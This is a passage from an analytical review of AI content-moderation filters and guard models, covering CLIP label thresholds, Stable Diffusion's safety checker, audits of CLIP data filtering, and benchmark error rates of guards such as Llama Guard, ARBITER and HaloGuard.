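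Competition between labels lets a developer correct a mistake by naming the harmless thing that the filter confuses with harm. It can also hide harm, since a "surgery" label might take most of the share for a picture of a stabbing. The shares always add up to 100%, however badly the labels fit, so if the only labels are "violence" and "nudity", one of them will get at least half for a picture of a bicycle. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) warns that CLIP will return some result for any set of labels a developer makes up.

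Radford and colleagues showed how much the choice of labels can affect the classification of real photographs. They used CLIP to classify 10,000 pictures of faces from FairFace, a dataset designed to balance age, gender and race. They started with fourteen labels that each combined a race with a gender, then added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). They then repeated the test with one more label, "child". The table gives the share of photographs that received a non-human or crime-related label.

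| Age of the person | Without "child" | With "child" |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

All the ordinary labels in the first test described men or women, so a young child's face may not have fitted any of them well. The word "child" had the same effect as "surgery" in the invented example. It offered a better match for a child's face, but didn't remove whatever made CLIP match that face with "thief". If each label had its own threshold, adding "child" would have made no difference to the other labels.

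In the first test, CLIP also gave a non-human label to 14.4% of the photographs of Black people and to at most 7.6% of those of any other group. It gave crime-related labels to 24.9% of the photographs of White people, 16.4% of those of Black people and 1.3% of those of East Asian people. No one at OpenAI had written a rule connecting any of these groups with apes or crime. A sensible filter wouldn't contain these deliberately offensive labels, but the same associations could influence a label such as "threatening behaviour".

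Lowering a threshold can expose weaker associations of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues tested CLIP on portraits of members of the US Congress, giving it 300 occupations to choose from. With a probability cut-off of 4%, the most probable labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When the cut-off was lowered to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A developer who lowers a threshold to catch more harm may also get more of these matches.

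### Stable Diffusion's image checker

The best-known filter built on CLIP checks the pictures that Stable Diffusion generates. It uses separate thresholds. The code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* (2023), published by a company that distributes AI models, calculates a score for each of 17 concepts:

score = cos(image, concept) − threshold + adjustment

If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the software flags the image, and one version of the code replaces it with a black rectangle. The adjustment is normally zero. According to a comment in the code, raising it makes the filter stricter but also blocks more harmless images.

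The code also contains three "special care" concepts with their own thresholds. Matching one of them doesn't block an image by itself, but it raises the adjustment to 0.01, which makes the other 17 concepts easier to match. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.185 to "explicit content" and matches none of the other 16 concepts. With a threshold of 0.19, its score is −0.005 and it passes. If it also matches a special care concept, its score becomes 0.005 and the software blocks it.

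People chose both the concepts and the thresholds. The Hugging Face user natolambert wrote *Add safety module functionality to readme* for Stable Diffusion's model card (the document that describes a model and its uses). It calls the thresholds "hand-engineered" and explains that the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. It also mentions the "class probability" of harmful concepts, which suggests that the concepts compete as labels, but in the code they do not. Boykis (2022), a software engineer who read the code, noted that it stores the concepts only as strings of numbers, and concluded that content safety was still largely a matter of human judgement.

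This made the checker harder to inspect than a word list. Its code works out which numbered concept an image matched but reports only whether the image failed. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* gives little help. It describes the tool as suitable for identifying NSFW ("not safe for work") images and lists "More information needed" for its developer, languages and licence.

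"Not safe for work" commonly covers gore as well as sex, but the labels that outside researchers recovered all refer to nudity or sex. The filter therefore doesn't stop violence or gore, as Quaye, Parrish and colleagues note in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024). CLIP can compare an image with the word "violence", but the list doesn't include that word.

The checker also blocked too much within the area it covered. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) avoided using it to measure how often Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images because it had a high false positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users and blocking such images. This distinction is reasonable because false positives distort the measurement, whereas a user who loses a harmless image can generate another.

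A "violence" label would have been easy to add, but its threshold would have been hard to choose. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) point out that a harmless caption about an operating room can lead an image generator to produce disturbing surgical pictures. Whether a filter should block those pictures depends on who will see them, and a one-word label cannot specify exceptions. Conversely, some harms are hard to see in an image. Poppi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless captions around harmful concepts, then generated an image from each new caption. In 30.5% of the pairs, the caption was unsafe but the image was not. A caption about fraud, for instance, may produce an ordinary office scene, which gives an image filter little to match to the label "fraud".

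Hugging Face did not carry the checker over to its software for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. In *SDXL Safety Checker*, a thread on the company's forum, developers asked for a replacement and got instructions for adding the old one.

### What CLIP removed from a training set

Companies and researchers also use CLIP to clean training data, without a list of harms. The software compares each image from the web with its caption and discards the pair if the similarity is too low, on the theory that a poor match means a useless caption. LAION filtered its LAION-5B dataset this way, and part of that dataset was used to train Stable Diffusion. The method isn't meant to remove harm, but it depends on the same comparisons as a harm filter, so it shows whose pictures and words CLIP matches poorly.

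Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited CLIP filtering in *Who's in and who's out?*, using 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, the raw collection behind the DataComp research benchmark. They kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity, a threshold of 0.243. To see which groups lost the most pairs, they searched the captions for the identity terms that Dodge's team had used in its audit of C4. They left out "black" and "white" because these words mostly described clothes in the captions.

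The CLIP filter kept captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" at much lower rates than captions with other identity terms. This resembles what the Shutterstock list did to C4, although CLIP had no list of forbidden words and had not learned to detect toxicity. The cause may be different, because pornographic sites often use some of these words as search terms, and a string of search terms describes a picture poorly. Nobody checked how many of the discarded pairs were harmless and well described, so the removal rates can't be read as false positive rates.

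Hong and colleagues also examined about 11,000 images in which Amazon's face analysis software found exactly one face. Images the software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering. The filter kept a higher proportion of the male images, which raised the difference to 63.9%. They call this exclusion amplification, because a group that starts with fewer images also loses a larger share of them. The filter kept a higher proportion of girls than boys among people the software judged to be under 20, but a higher proportion of men than women among older people.

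The researchers grouped faces by their similarity, as measured by CLIP, to photographs of people who had stated their race. The filter removed the largest share of images in the Asian group, followed by the White, Latino and Black groups. Language made a clearer difference. The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions, compared with 30% of all pairs, as one would expect from a model trained on English. It also kept a larger share of pairs from Western websites than from others, and some of that gap remained among pairs with English captions.

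These comparisons rely on guesses about who is in a picture, and face analysis software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The groups' images may also come from websites whose captions differ in quality. The audit therefore can't show that CLIP would score two equally good captions differently because of the group they mention. That would take a test that changes only the identity term, like the one Dixon and colleagues ran on Jigsaw's classifier. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered data learns from fewer examples of the groups whose images were removed more often.

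The filter could not replace one aimed at harm. In a separate sample of 4,104 pairs from websites that an outside service had classed as unsafe for work, it kept 1,038 (25%), not far below the overall rate of 30%. It did remove all but 11 of the 211 openly sexual captions that the researchers found among the 4,104 pairs. All 211 had already passed a filter designed to catch sexual text.

### Collecting images with 8,480 descriptions

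Developers now use CLIP to find harmful images as well as remove them. For *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sought examples to train guard models that judge images and conversations about them. They started with more than 200 million internet photographs, plus images they generated, and divided harm into 15 categories with 55 narrower classes.

A class name is too short to cover everything that belongs in the class, so two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5, wrote about ten key phrases and more than 150 scene descriptions for each class. These made up over 8,480 short texts, called anchors. CLIP compared every image with every anchor. If an image's best match had a similarity above 0.3, the image was kept and given that anchor's harm category.

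This procedure combines the two rules. An image is included if it matches at least one anchor closely enough to meet the threshold, so adding an anchor can only bring in more images. The closest-matching anchor then determines the image's category, so adding an anchor can also move an image from one category to another.

Wrong matches do limited damage here because CLIP only selects candidates. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, then separately judged whether each image was safe and which category it belonged to, and the researchers discarded images on which the models disagreed. Human reviewers inspected the anchors. They later checked 4,500 items from the dataset, including 100 images per category, and found 94.3% correct.

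That check can't reveal what the anchors missed. If no anchor resembles a particular kind of harmful image, CLIP never passes that kind to the stronger models, and the finished dataset contains few or no examples of it. Hatebase limited the Davidson dataset in the same way. Over 8,000 scene descriptions cover far more than a list of slurs does, but the guard models still learn mainly from images that matched those descriptions. The language models that wrote the descriptions may also have left out scenes that people from other cultures would have thought of.

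### Which faults of word lists remain

Labels largely solve the problem of exact spelling. On HateCheck's five tests of hateful sentences with altered spelling, Goldzycher and Schneider's one-sentence label caught between 87.9% and 97.7% of cases. It also passed 76.7% of the harmless sentences that use a slur's spelling in another sense. Their additional checks lowered accuracy by about 12 points on two of the spelling tests, mainly because the target check failed when the model didn't recognise a misspelled group name.

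Zero-shot filters still miss harms that their labels don't cover, although each label covers more than a single blocked word. The label "violence" can match a massacre, a beating or a stabbing without an entry for each. But Goldzycher and Schneider warn that their target check would let through hate against any protected group it doesn't cover. A list can also include entries that don't belong. The 578 concepts that Poppi and colleagues took from an earlier project as harmful include "LGBTQ+ individuals", next to "homophobia" and "transphobia". In their work, a language model separately classifies each caption written around a concept as safe or unsafe, so the entry alone doesn't get a caption marked unsafe. But a filter that flagged whatever resembled that entry would make the same mistake as a blocklist that contains "gay".

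Associations that a model picked up from the web are a new source of error. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023), researchers had CLIP choose among the labels "man", "woman", "missing person" and "suspected murderer" for an ordinary photograph of a man and a woman. Drawing a circle around one of the people made the last two labels more likely. The researchers suspect that CLIP's training data included police footage and missing person reports in which people were circled.

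A developer who finds that the filter connects a circle with murder has no list entry to delete. The developer can reword the label, adjust its threshold or add a competing label, as OpenAI's researchers did with "child", but each change can also alter the results for other images.

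## Guard models that read written harm categories

The written harm categories that guard models read can include definitions and exceptions, which a label such as "violence" has no room for. Developers mostly use these models with chatbots, to check a user's prompt before the chatbot answers and the reply before the user sees it. Developers also train guard models on labelled examples, so a model's errors can come from the written categories or from the labels on those examples.

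### How a guard model reaches a verdict

The software joins an instruction, the harm categories and the message into one text, and the model calculates a probability for each word that could come next. As Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Reconstructed*, most guards learn to predict a single word at this point, "safe" or "unsafe". The two probabilities give a score:

score = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe"))

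Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6, "safe" 0.3 and all other words together 0.1. The score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 flags the message. The calculation is the same for a guard that outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether a message breaks the policy. Some guards then output the category as well.

The instruction given to a guard model can be short. The one for LR-Guard, printed in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), defines an unsafe prompt as one that "requests or encourages harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous actions". It also tells the model to copy out the exact words that make a prompt unsafe, so a moderator can see what triggered the guard, almost as they could with a word list.

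Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, which makes the best case that a prompt is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, and compares the two. This takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a guard that answers directly. Two annotators read 200 of these comparisons and found that about 15% did not match the final verdict, so the written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of the decision.

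A guard that judges a chatbot's reply usually reads the user's prompt too, and the prompt can change its verdict. Lek and colleagues paired 250 harmless replies first with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one. The harmful prompt raised the share of replies labeled unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, a guard from Alibaba, and by 31 points for WildGuard, an open guard. It hardly changed the verdicts of ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging prompts and replies. The layout of a guard's instructions can therefore affect its verdicts, as can the definitions they contain.

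### Learned categories and supplied policies

Many guard models learn a fixed set of harm categories in training. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. GLiGuard (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller model, falls between the two. It reads category names as part of its input, so a developer can choose which to include, but it supports only 14 types of harm.

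GLiGuard gives each category its own score, with a threshold of 0.5. In the configuration its developers chose for their main results, GLiGuard labels a prompt unsafe if it matches any harm category. But the model reads all the category names together, and each name can affect the scores of the others. Adding a category could therefore change the result for an existing one, which can't happen when a developer adds a word to a list.

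Training can matter more than the written definition. Islam and colleagues trained three versions of LR-Guard with the same instruction but different labelled data. This table gives each version's error rates on two sets of test prompts.

| Training data | AEGIS 2.0: harmless flagged | AEGIS 2.0: harmful missed | WildGuardMix: harmless flagged | WildGuardMix: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
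| AEGIS 2.0 | 16.5% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 12.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 40.1% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| ToxicChat | 12.4% | 27.8% | 6.6% | 37.4% |

The version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 40.1% of the harmless AEGIS prompts, more than twice as many as the version trained on AEGIS data. The figures come from one training run per version, but overall scores varied little between runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The datasets probably have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and each version learned the threshold in its own data. A developer could not predict the difference from the instruction alone.

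### Harms without a category

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) was an early test that showed what can happen when a filter has no category for a harm. The researchers wrote 100 dangerous prompts, 20 in each of five areas: child abuse, physical harm, illegal items, scams, and a group covering suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. They collected 3,000 replies from 15 chatbots. Three annotators labelled each reply and judged 608 unsafe by majority vote. The researchers then ran five filters on the replies together with their prompts.

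OpenAI's moderation service had no category for scams or illegal items, and it caught 4% of the unsafe replies about scams and none of those about illegal items. Perspective API had no category that directly matched any of the five areas, and it caught none of the unsafe replies about physical harm and 1% of those about illegal items.

Having a written category for a harm didn't guarantee that a model would detect it. OpenAI's service had a category for violence but caught none of the unsafe replies about physical harm. The first version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, passed every safe reply about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but caught only 1% of the unsafe ones. Vidgen and colleagues suggest that a different threshold might narrow such gaps.

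The best filter was GPT-4, a general-purpose language model instructed to judge whether a reply was safe. It was given no list of harm areas, yet it caught 95% of the unsafe replies and passed 88% of the safe ones. A capable model can therefore recognise harms that nobody has listed for it. Leaving out the categories may not have helped, though, since GPT-4 was also very capable for its time.

These filters are now old, but gaps in coverage persist. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models, including Llama Guard 3 and the general-purpose Llama 3.1, on 12 collections of hate speech, stereotypes and biased statements about gender and jobs. The models received prompts with a policy describing nine characteristics, such as race, religion and disability, and had to identify which of them a text targeted.

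The table gives F1 scores for three of the collections. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). It is zero if a filter catches nothing and 100% if it makes no mistakes. For these tests, the researchers also gave each model ten labelled examples similar to the text it was classifying.

| Collection | Content | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate speech | 90 | 92 |
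| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36 | 76 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and jobs | 0 | 92 |

Llama Guard 3 found hate speech almost as well as the much larger Llama 3.1 but caught none of the biased statements in BEC-Pro, despite being given the policy and the examples. Its safety training may have trained it on a narrower definition of harm, which the new policy couldn't override. Missing these statements may be acceptable for most chatbots, because few developers would want to block an ordinary sentence about a woman's job. But a developer who uses the guard to search training data for stereotypes would miss many of them.

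Model size doesn't explain the whole difference. Without examples, Llama Guard 3 missed 44% of biased texts across all the collections and flagged 18% of unbiased ones. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 of the same size missed only 11% but flagged 69%, so it applied the policy far too broadly. DeBERTa, a smaller model that the researchers trained on labelled texts from the same collections, missed 7.5% and flagged 20%. It had the advantage of training on the kind of text in the test, but the result suggests that labelled examples can still help more than a written policy.

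The newest guards also score lower on stereotypes than on open hate. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, ARBITER scored an F1 of 100% on toxic language and hate speech but 86.6% on stereotypes and discrimination, its lowest score across 14 categories. LR-Guard scored 100% and 84.9% on the same two categories.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

The prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are all dangerous, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score. XSTest also checks whether a guard wrongly flags harmless prompts. Some of its prompts are harmless but use words common in dangerous ones, such as "bomb" in "How can I not bomb the test at school?" Others are harmful, so a guard can't do well by passing everything.

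ARBITER flagged 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts and missed 3.0% of the harmful ones. LR-Guard flagged 4.0% and missed 4.5%. These rates fit a test with 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, so ARBITER wrongly flagged only two more prompts than LR-Guard.

Islam and colleagues give only precision and recall for two versions of Llama Guard. If those figures come from the same mix of prompts, they imply that Llama Guard 3 flagged about 3.2% of the harmless prompts and missed 20% of the harmful ones, while Llama Guard 4 flagged about 6.8% and missed 22.5%. On that assumption, Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly fewer harmless prompts than ARBITER but missed almost seven times as many harmful ones.

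A low false-positive rate on XSTest doesn't carry over to other harmless prompts. The version of ARBITER that flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest flagged 38.5% of those in AEGIS 2.0. It may have learned that "bomb" has several meanings while still classifying harm differently from the AEGIS annotators.

PHTest is another collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues ran 13 guards on it, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The last column of this table gives each guard's average F1 on six other tests that mix harmful and harmless items.

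| Guard | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 on mixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 19.7% | 83.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |

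The guards with the fewest false positives did worse on the mixed tests. ShieldGemma 27B flagged only 2.0% of the harmless prompts, but its F1 was low, so it probably missed a lot of harmful content at the threshold of 0.5. Among the guards with an F1 above 80, LLaDA-Guard had the fewest false positives, but it flagged about one harmless prompt in eight.

NotInject tests more directly whether the effect of suspicious words grows with their number. Its prompts are all harmless, but each contains one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI model in text the model reads. The percentages below are false positive rates, and they imply 113 prompts for each number of suspicious words.

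| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite Guardian, IBM's guard, went from 2 wrong flags to 12. If each trigger word had independently set it off 1.77% of the time, as in a simple word list, three words would have produced a rate of about 5.2%. The actual rate was twice that, so several suspicious words together may affect the guard more than the same words would separately, though the prompts with three trigger words could also differ in other ways. The other guards' increases amount to at most four prompts each and could be due to chance. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged none of 339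 prompts, but that result is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 0.9%.

A word list containing the trigger words would flag every NotInject prompt, so these far lower rates show that guard models use the rest of the sentence. But Lek and colleagues also found signs that a short phrase can dominate the score. They fed guards the XSTest prompts a little at a time and recalculated the score at each step. In several guards, the score often jumped from near zero to near certainty when an alarming phrase appeared. In one example the phrase was "credit card details", and moving it to another part of the prompt could reverse the verdict.

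They blame the way guards learn. A guard that only has to predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe", can succeed in training by relying on a few telling phrases and ignoring the rest. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how well each label explains the whole text:

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

The guard hides some of the words and measures how well it can predict them, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. If it predicts them better under the unsafe assumption, the score s is above zero and the guard flags the text. An alarming word raises s, but the rest of the sentence can lower it again.

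The researchers tested whether the method itself helped by having the same trained model predict the single word "safe" or "unsafe". This gave an average F1 of about 79 on five mixed tests, compared with about 83 for the new method. The comparison didn't include PHTest or NotInject, so it supports the method in general but doesn't show that the method reduces errors caused by alarming words.

### Harmful and harmless texts with the same vocabulary

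Another remedy changes the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware AI and researchers at an Indian institute, describes a guard that screens user prompts and was trained on pairs of texts. The developers wrote 46 policies, 29 for harmful material and 17 for harmless material, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. Language models then generated training prompts from these descriptions. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different purpose, such as teaching, journalism or medical care.

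To take an invented example, a request for an email that tricks people into giving up their passwords might be paired with a question about how to teach staff to recognise such emails. Suppose "phishing" appears in 1,000 harmful training prompts and 50 harmless ones. A model that flags every prompt containing the word will be right about 95% of the time on those prompts. Once the developers add 950 harmless prompts with the word, flagging them all will be right only half the time, and the model will have to learn from the rest of the prompt. Dixon and colleagues balanced identity terms in much the same way, while HaloGuard's developers tried to balance the vocabulary of every harm in their policies.

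On seven tests of prompt safety, the smaller version of HaloGuard flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts on average and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 was 90.9, higher than any other open guard's in the comparison, including some over 30 times its size. The larger version scored 92.0 and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. These are the developers' own figures. They don't isolate the effect of the pairs, because HaloGuard also differs from other guards in its policies and the rest of its training data. The developers reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were labelling mistakes in the tests.

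Pairing harmful and harmless examples can only correct the associations that the developers thought to balance. The training data has neither a harmful example nor a harmless counterpart for harms outside the 2,940 subcategories. The developers also balanced the data by language, including both harmful and harmless prompts in each of the 46 languages so that the choice of language doesn't become a sign of harm.

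Developers could in principle do the same for African American English (AAE), but the tests above don't show whether guard models need it. XSTest, PHTest and NotInject test reactions to particular words, not to a dialect. Evidence from image generators is mixed. In *Not Safe for All*, the safeguard PromptGuard penalised the dialect but SLD did not.

### Four filters and three guards on web text

Guard models may still resemble word lists in some ways. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared seven systems on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Four were filters for cleaning training data: a version of the Hatebase list, the Shutterstock list used to filter C4, a toxicity classifier built for the Dolma corpus and trained on Jigsaw's data, and HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from banned Reddit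 communities. The other three were guard models of about the same size: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which academic researchers built with 66 harm categories.

They measured how far the systems agreed with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The Shutterstock list had a κ of 0.25 with Llama Guard and 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard. MD-Judge had a κ of 0.60 with Qwen3Guard but only 0.34 with Llama Guard, so by this measure it agreed more with the Shutterstock list than with Llama Guard.

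The guards' decisions correlate strongly with blocklist words, as the researchers conclude, but this doesn't show that the guards match words. The Shutterstock list mainly targets sexual vocabulary, and guard models usually have a category for sexual content, so a guard that classified every sentence correctly by its meaning would still agree with the list whenever the list caught real pornography. The guards' weak agreement with Hatebase fits this explanation, because a guard that simply reacted to offensive words should also have reacted to slurs.

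The team then compared sentences that mentioned different groups. The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
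| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All three guards and the Shutterstock list flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often because its list contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people. A list without the slurs people use against a group will also miss abuse of that group, so the lower flagging rate isn't necessarily good for transgender people.

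The paper's figures don't fully support its conclusion that all the filters and guards over-flag marginalised groups. Dolma's classifier and HateBERT showed little or no difference for transgender people. Llama Guard flagged mentions of non-binary people slightly less often than mentions of men (18.9% against 19.4%), and MD-Judge flagged them clearly less often (23.8% against 31.3%).

### How much of the gap could come from the sample

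The percentages are high because every sentence in this comparison had already set off at least one of the four filters. In a separate set of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guards flagged only about 1.5 to 4.2%. Qwen3Guard's 68.3% therefore applies to sentences about transgender people that at least one filter had already flagged, not to all such sentences on the web.

This selection can also create a gap in flag rates between groups. A sentence about a cisgender person might have entered the sample because it contained an insult, and one about a transgender person because it contained a sexual word. If guards flag sexual content more often than insults, they will flag more of the sentences about transgender people, even if the group mentioned has no effect on their output.

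A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose Qwen3Guard flags 70% of the sentences with a Shutterstock word and 20% of the others, whichever group they mention. In a sample where half the sentences contain such a word, that would produce a κ of 0.5, close to the reported value. Given how often each group's sentences contain a listed word, the guard would then flag

- cisgender mentions: 0.485 × 70% + 0.515 × 20% ≈ 44%
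- transgender mentions: 0.768 × 70% + 0.232 × 20% ≈ 58%

The first figure matches the real one, and the second is 10 percentage points too low. On these assumptions, the choice of sentences would explain about 14 points of the 25-point gap between the groups. By the same calculation, it would explain about half of the gap between women and men. The rest could come from a reaction to the identity terms themselves, or from sexual content that the list misses.

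The largest gap in the study may have a similar cause. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the Central America sentences, while Hatebase flagged 0.2% and Dolma's classifier 8.1%. This pattern is more likely to come from sexual advertisements that repeat the same phrases than from ordinary writing about the region.

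These flag rates are not false positive rates, because nobody labelled all the sentences as harmful or harmless. Dixon and colleagues swapped other identity terms in otherwise identical sentences, and doing the same with "transgender" and "cisgender" would show whether the word itself affects what the guards flag.

### Harms that no filter caught

The guards' categories explain much of what they flagged among the 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters. About 35% of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property and 34% for privacy, two categories that no filter covered. Qwen3Guard most often flagged non-violent illegal acts (24%) and politically sensitive topics (23%). MD-Judge put 75% of its flags, or 2,948 sentences, under "representation and toxicity", which three of the filters are meant to catch.

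Stranisci and colleagues treat these flags as harms that the filters missed. Some probably were, such as instructions to switch off antivirus software after downloading pirated software. But all three guards also flagged an accusation that the Democratic Party was using asylum to bring in voters, which annotators thought should stay because it expressed a political viewpoint. Unless people check the flags, we cannot tell whether a guard with more categories is catching more harm or only making more kinds of false positive.

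Two linguistics students working as interns read a smaller sample of 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guard model had flagged. One flagged sentence they would have kept came from a review that praised the characters of a lesbian and a Black drag queen.

Taken literally, the second figure means that fewer than one in ten of the guards' flags were right. But the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed, where at least one system must be wrong, so the guards would probably do better on a random sample. The students also used a different standard, weighing the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, while the guards judged each sentence as if a chatbot user had sent it. The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences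 (κ = 0.46), and a larger and more varied group might have kept fewer sentences.

The annotators' reasons show how hard it would be to write a better category. They cited practical information 76 times and political viewpoints 54 times as reasons for keeping sentences. One sentence they wanted to keep described how doctors examine warts, which Qwen3Guard had marked as "controversial". Their reasons conflicted on sexual advertisements. They marked an advertisement for webcam performers for removal because it objectified sex workers, but recommended keeping one for call girls because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. Anyone writing a policy on sexual content would have to decide which of these reasons should prevail.

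## What rewriting the description corrects and what it leaves

A developer whose filter flags too many harmless posts can rewrite its policy without collecting new examples or retraining the model. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, measured how much a fuller policy helps. They gave different amounts of the social network Bluesky's moderation policy to general-purpose models that read text and images, then compared the models' decisions on 4,000 posts with the researchers' own decisions.

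### Labels, reasons and detailed rules

The test has four groups of 1,000 posts. Two researchers read every post, and a third settled their disagreements.

- Random posts, 2.7% of which they judged unsafe
- Posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled (83.7% unsafe)
- Posts without a label that closely resembled the labelled ones (34.6% unsafe)
- Posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and public bodies (none unsafe)

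The policy was divided into 242 words defining the labels, 1,574 words of reasons and principles, and 1,198 words of detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed rules came from Hive, a company whose software applies some of the labels.

Given only the label definitions, the models flagged far more of the random posts than people did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by up to 25%. The reasons also helped, especially with the Qwen models, but adding them to the detailed rules slightly increased flagging. The table shows results on the random posts with the full policy.

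| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Even with 3,000 words of policy, the best model missed a third of the harmful posts. It wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of the harmless posts, but harmful posts were so rare that these errors made up almost half of its flags. The random posts included only about 27 harmful ones, so a single post changes recall by nearly four percentage points.

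A model's F1 can rise because it flags posts more cautiously, which helps when harm is rare, even if it is no better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. The researchers also tried replacing the reasons and detailed rules with ten typical past decisions for each label. Gemma 4's F1 was then 0.47, close to the 0.52 it reached with the full policy, but its errors were quite different. With the examples, it missed 8% of the harmful posts and made about 2.2 wrong flags for every correct one, compared with 33% and about 1.4 with the full policy. A platform worried about threats might prefer the examples, although they made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower.

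Detailed rules also leave room for interpretation. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions on posts Bluesky had labelled. Each model left about half of the 177 rules uncited. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen3.5 called it safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 the exceptions to it. When two of the researchers judged which model had decided better, they agreed on only 40% of these rude-or-safe cases. It is unclear whether more rules would settle such disagreements.

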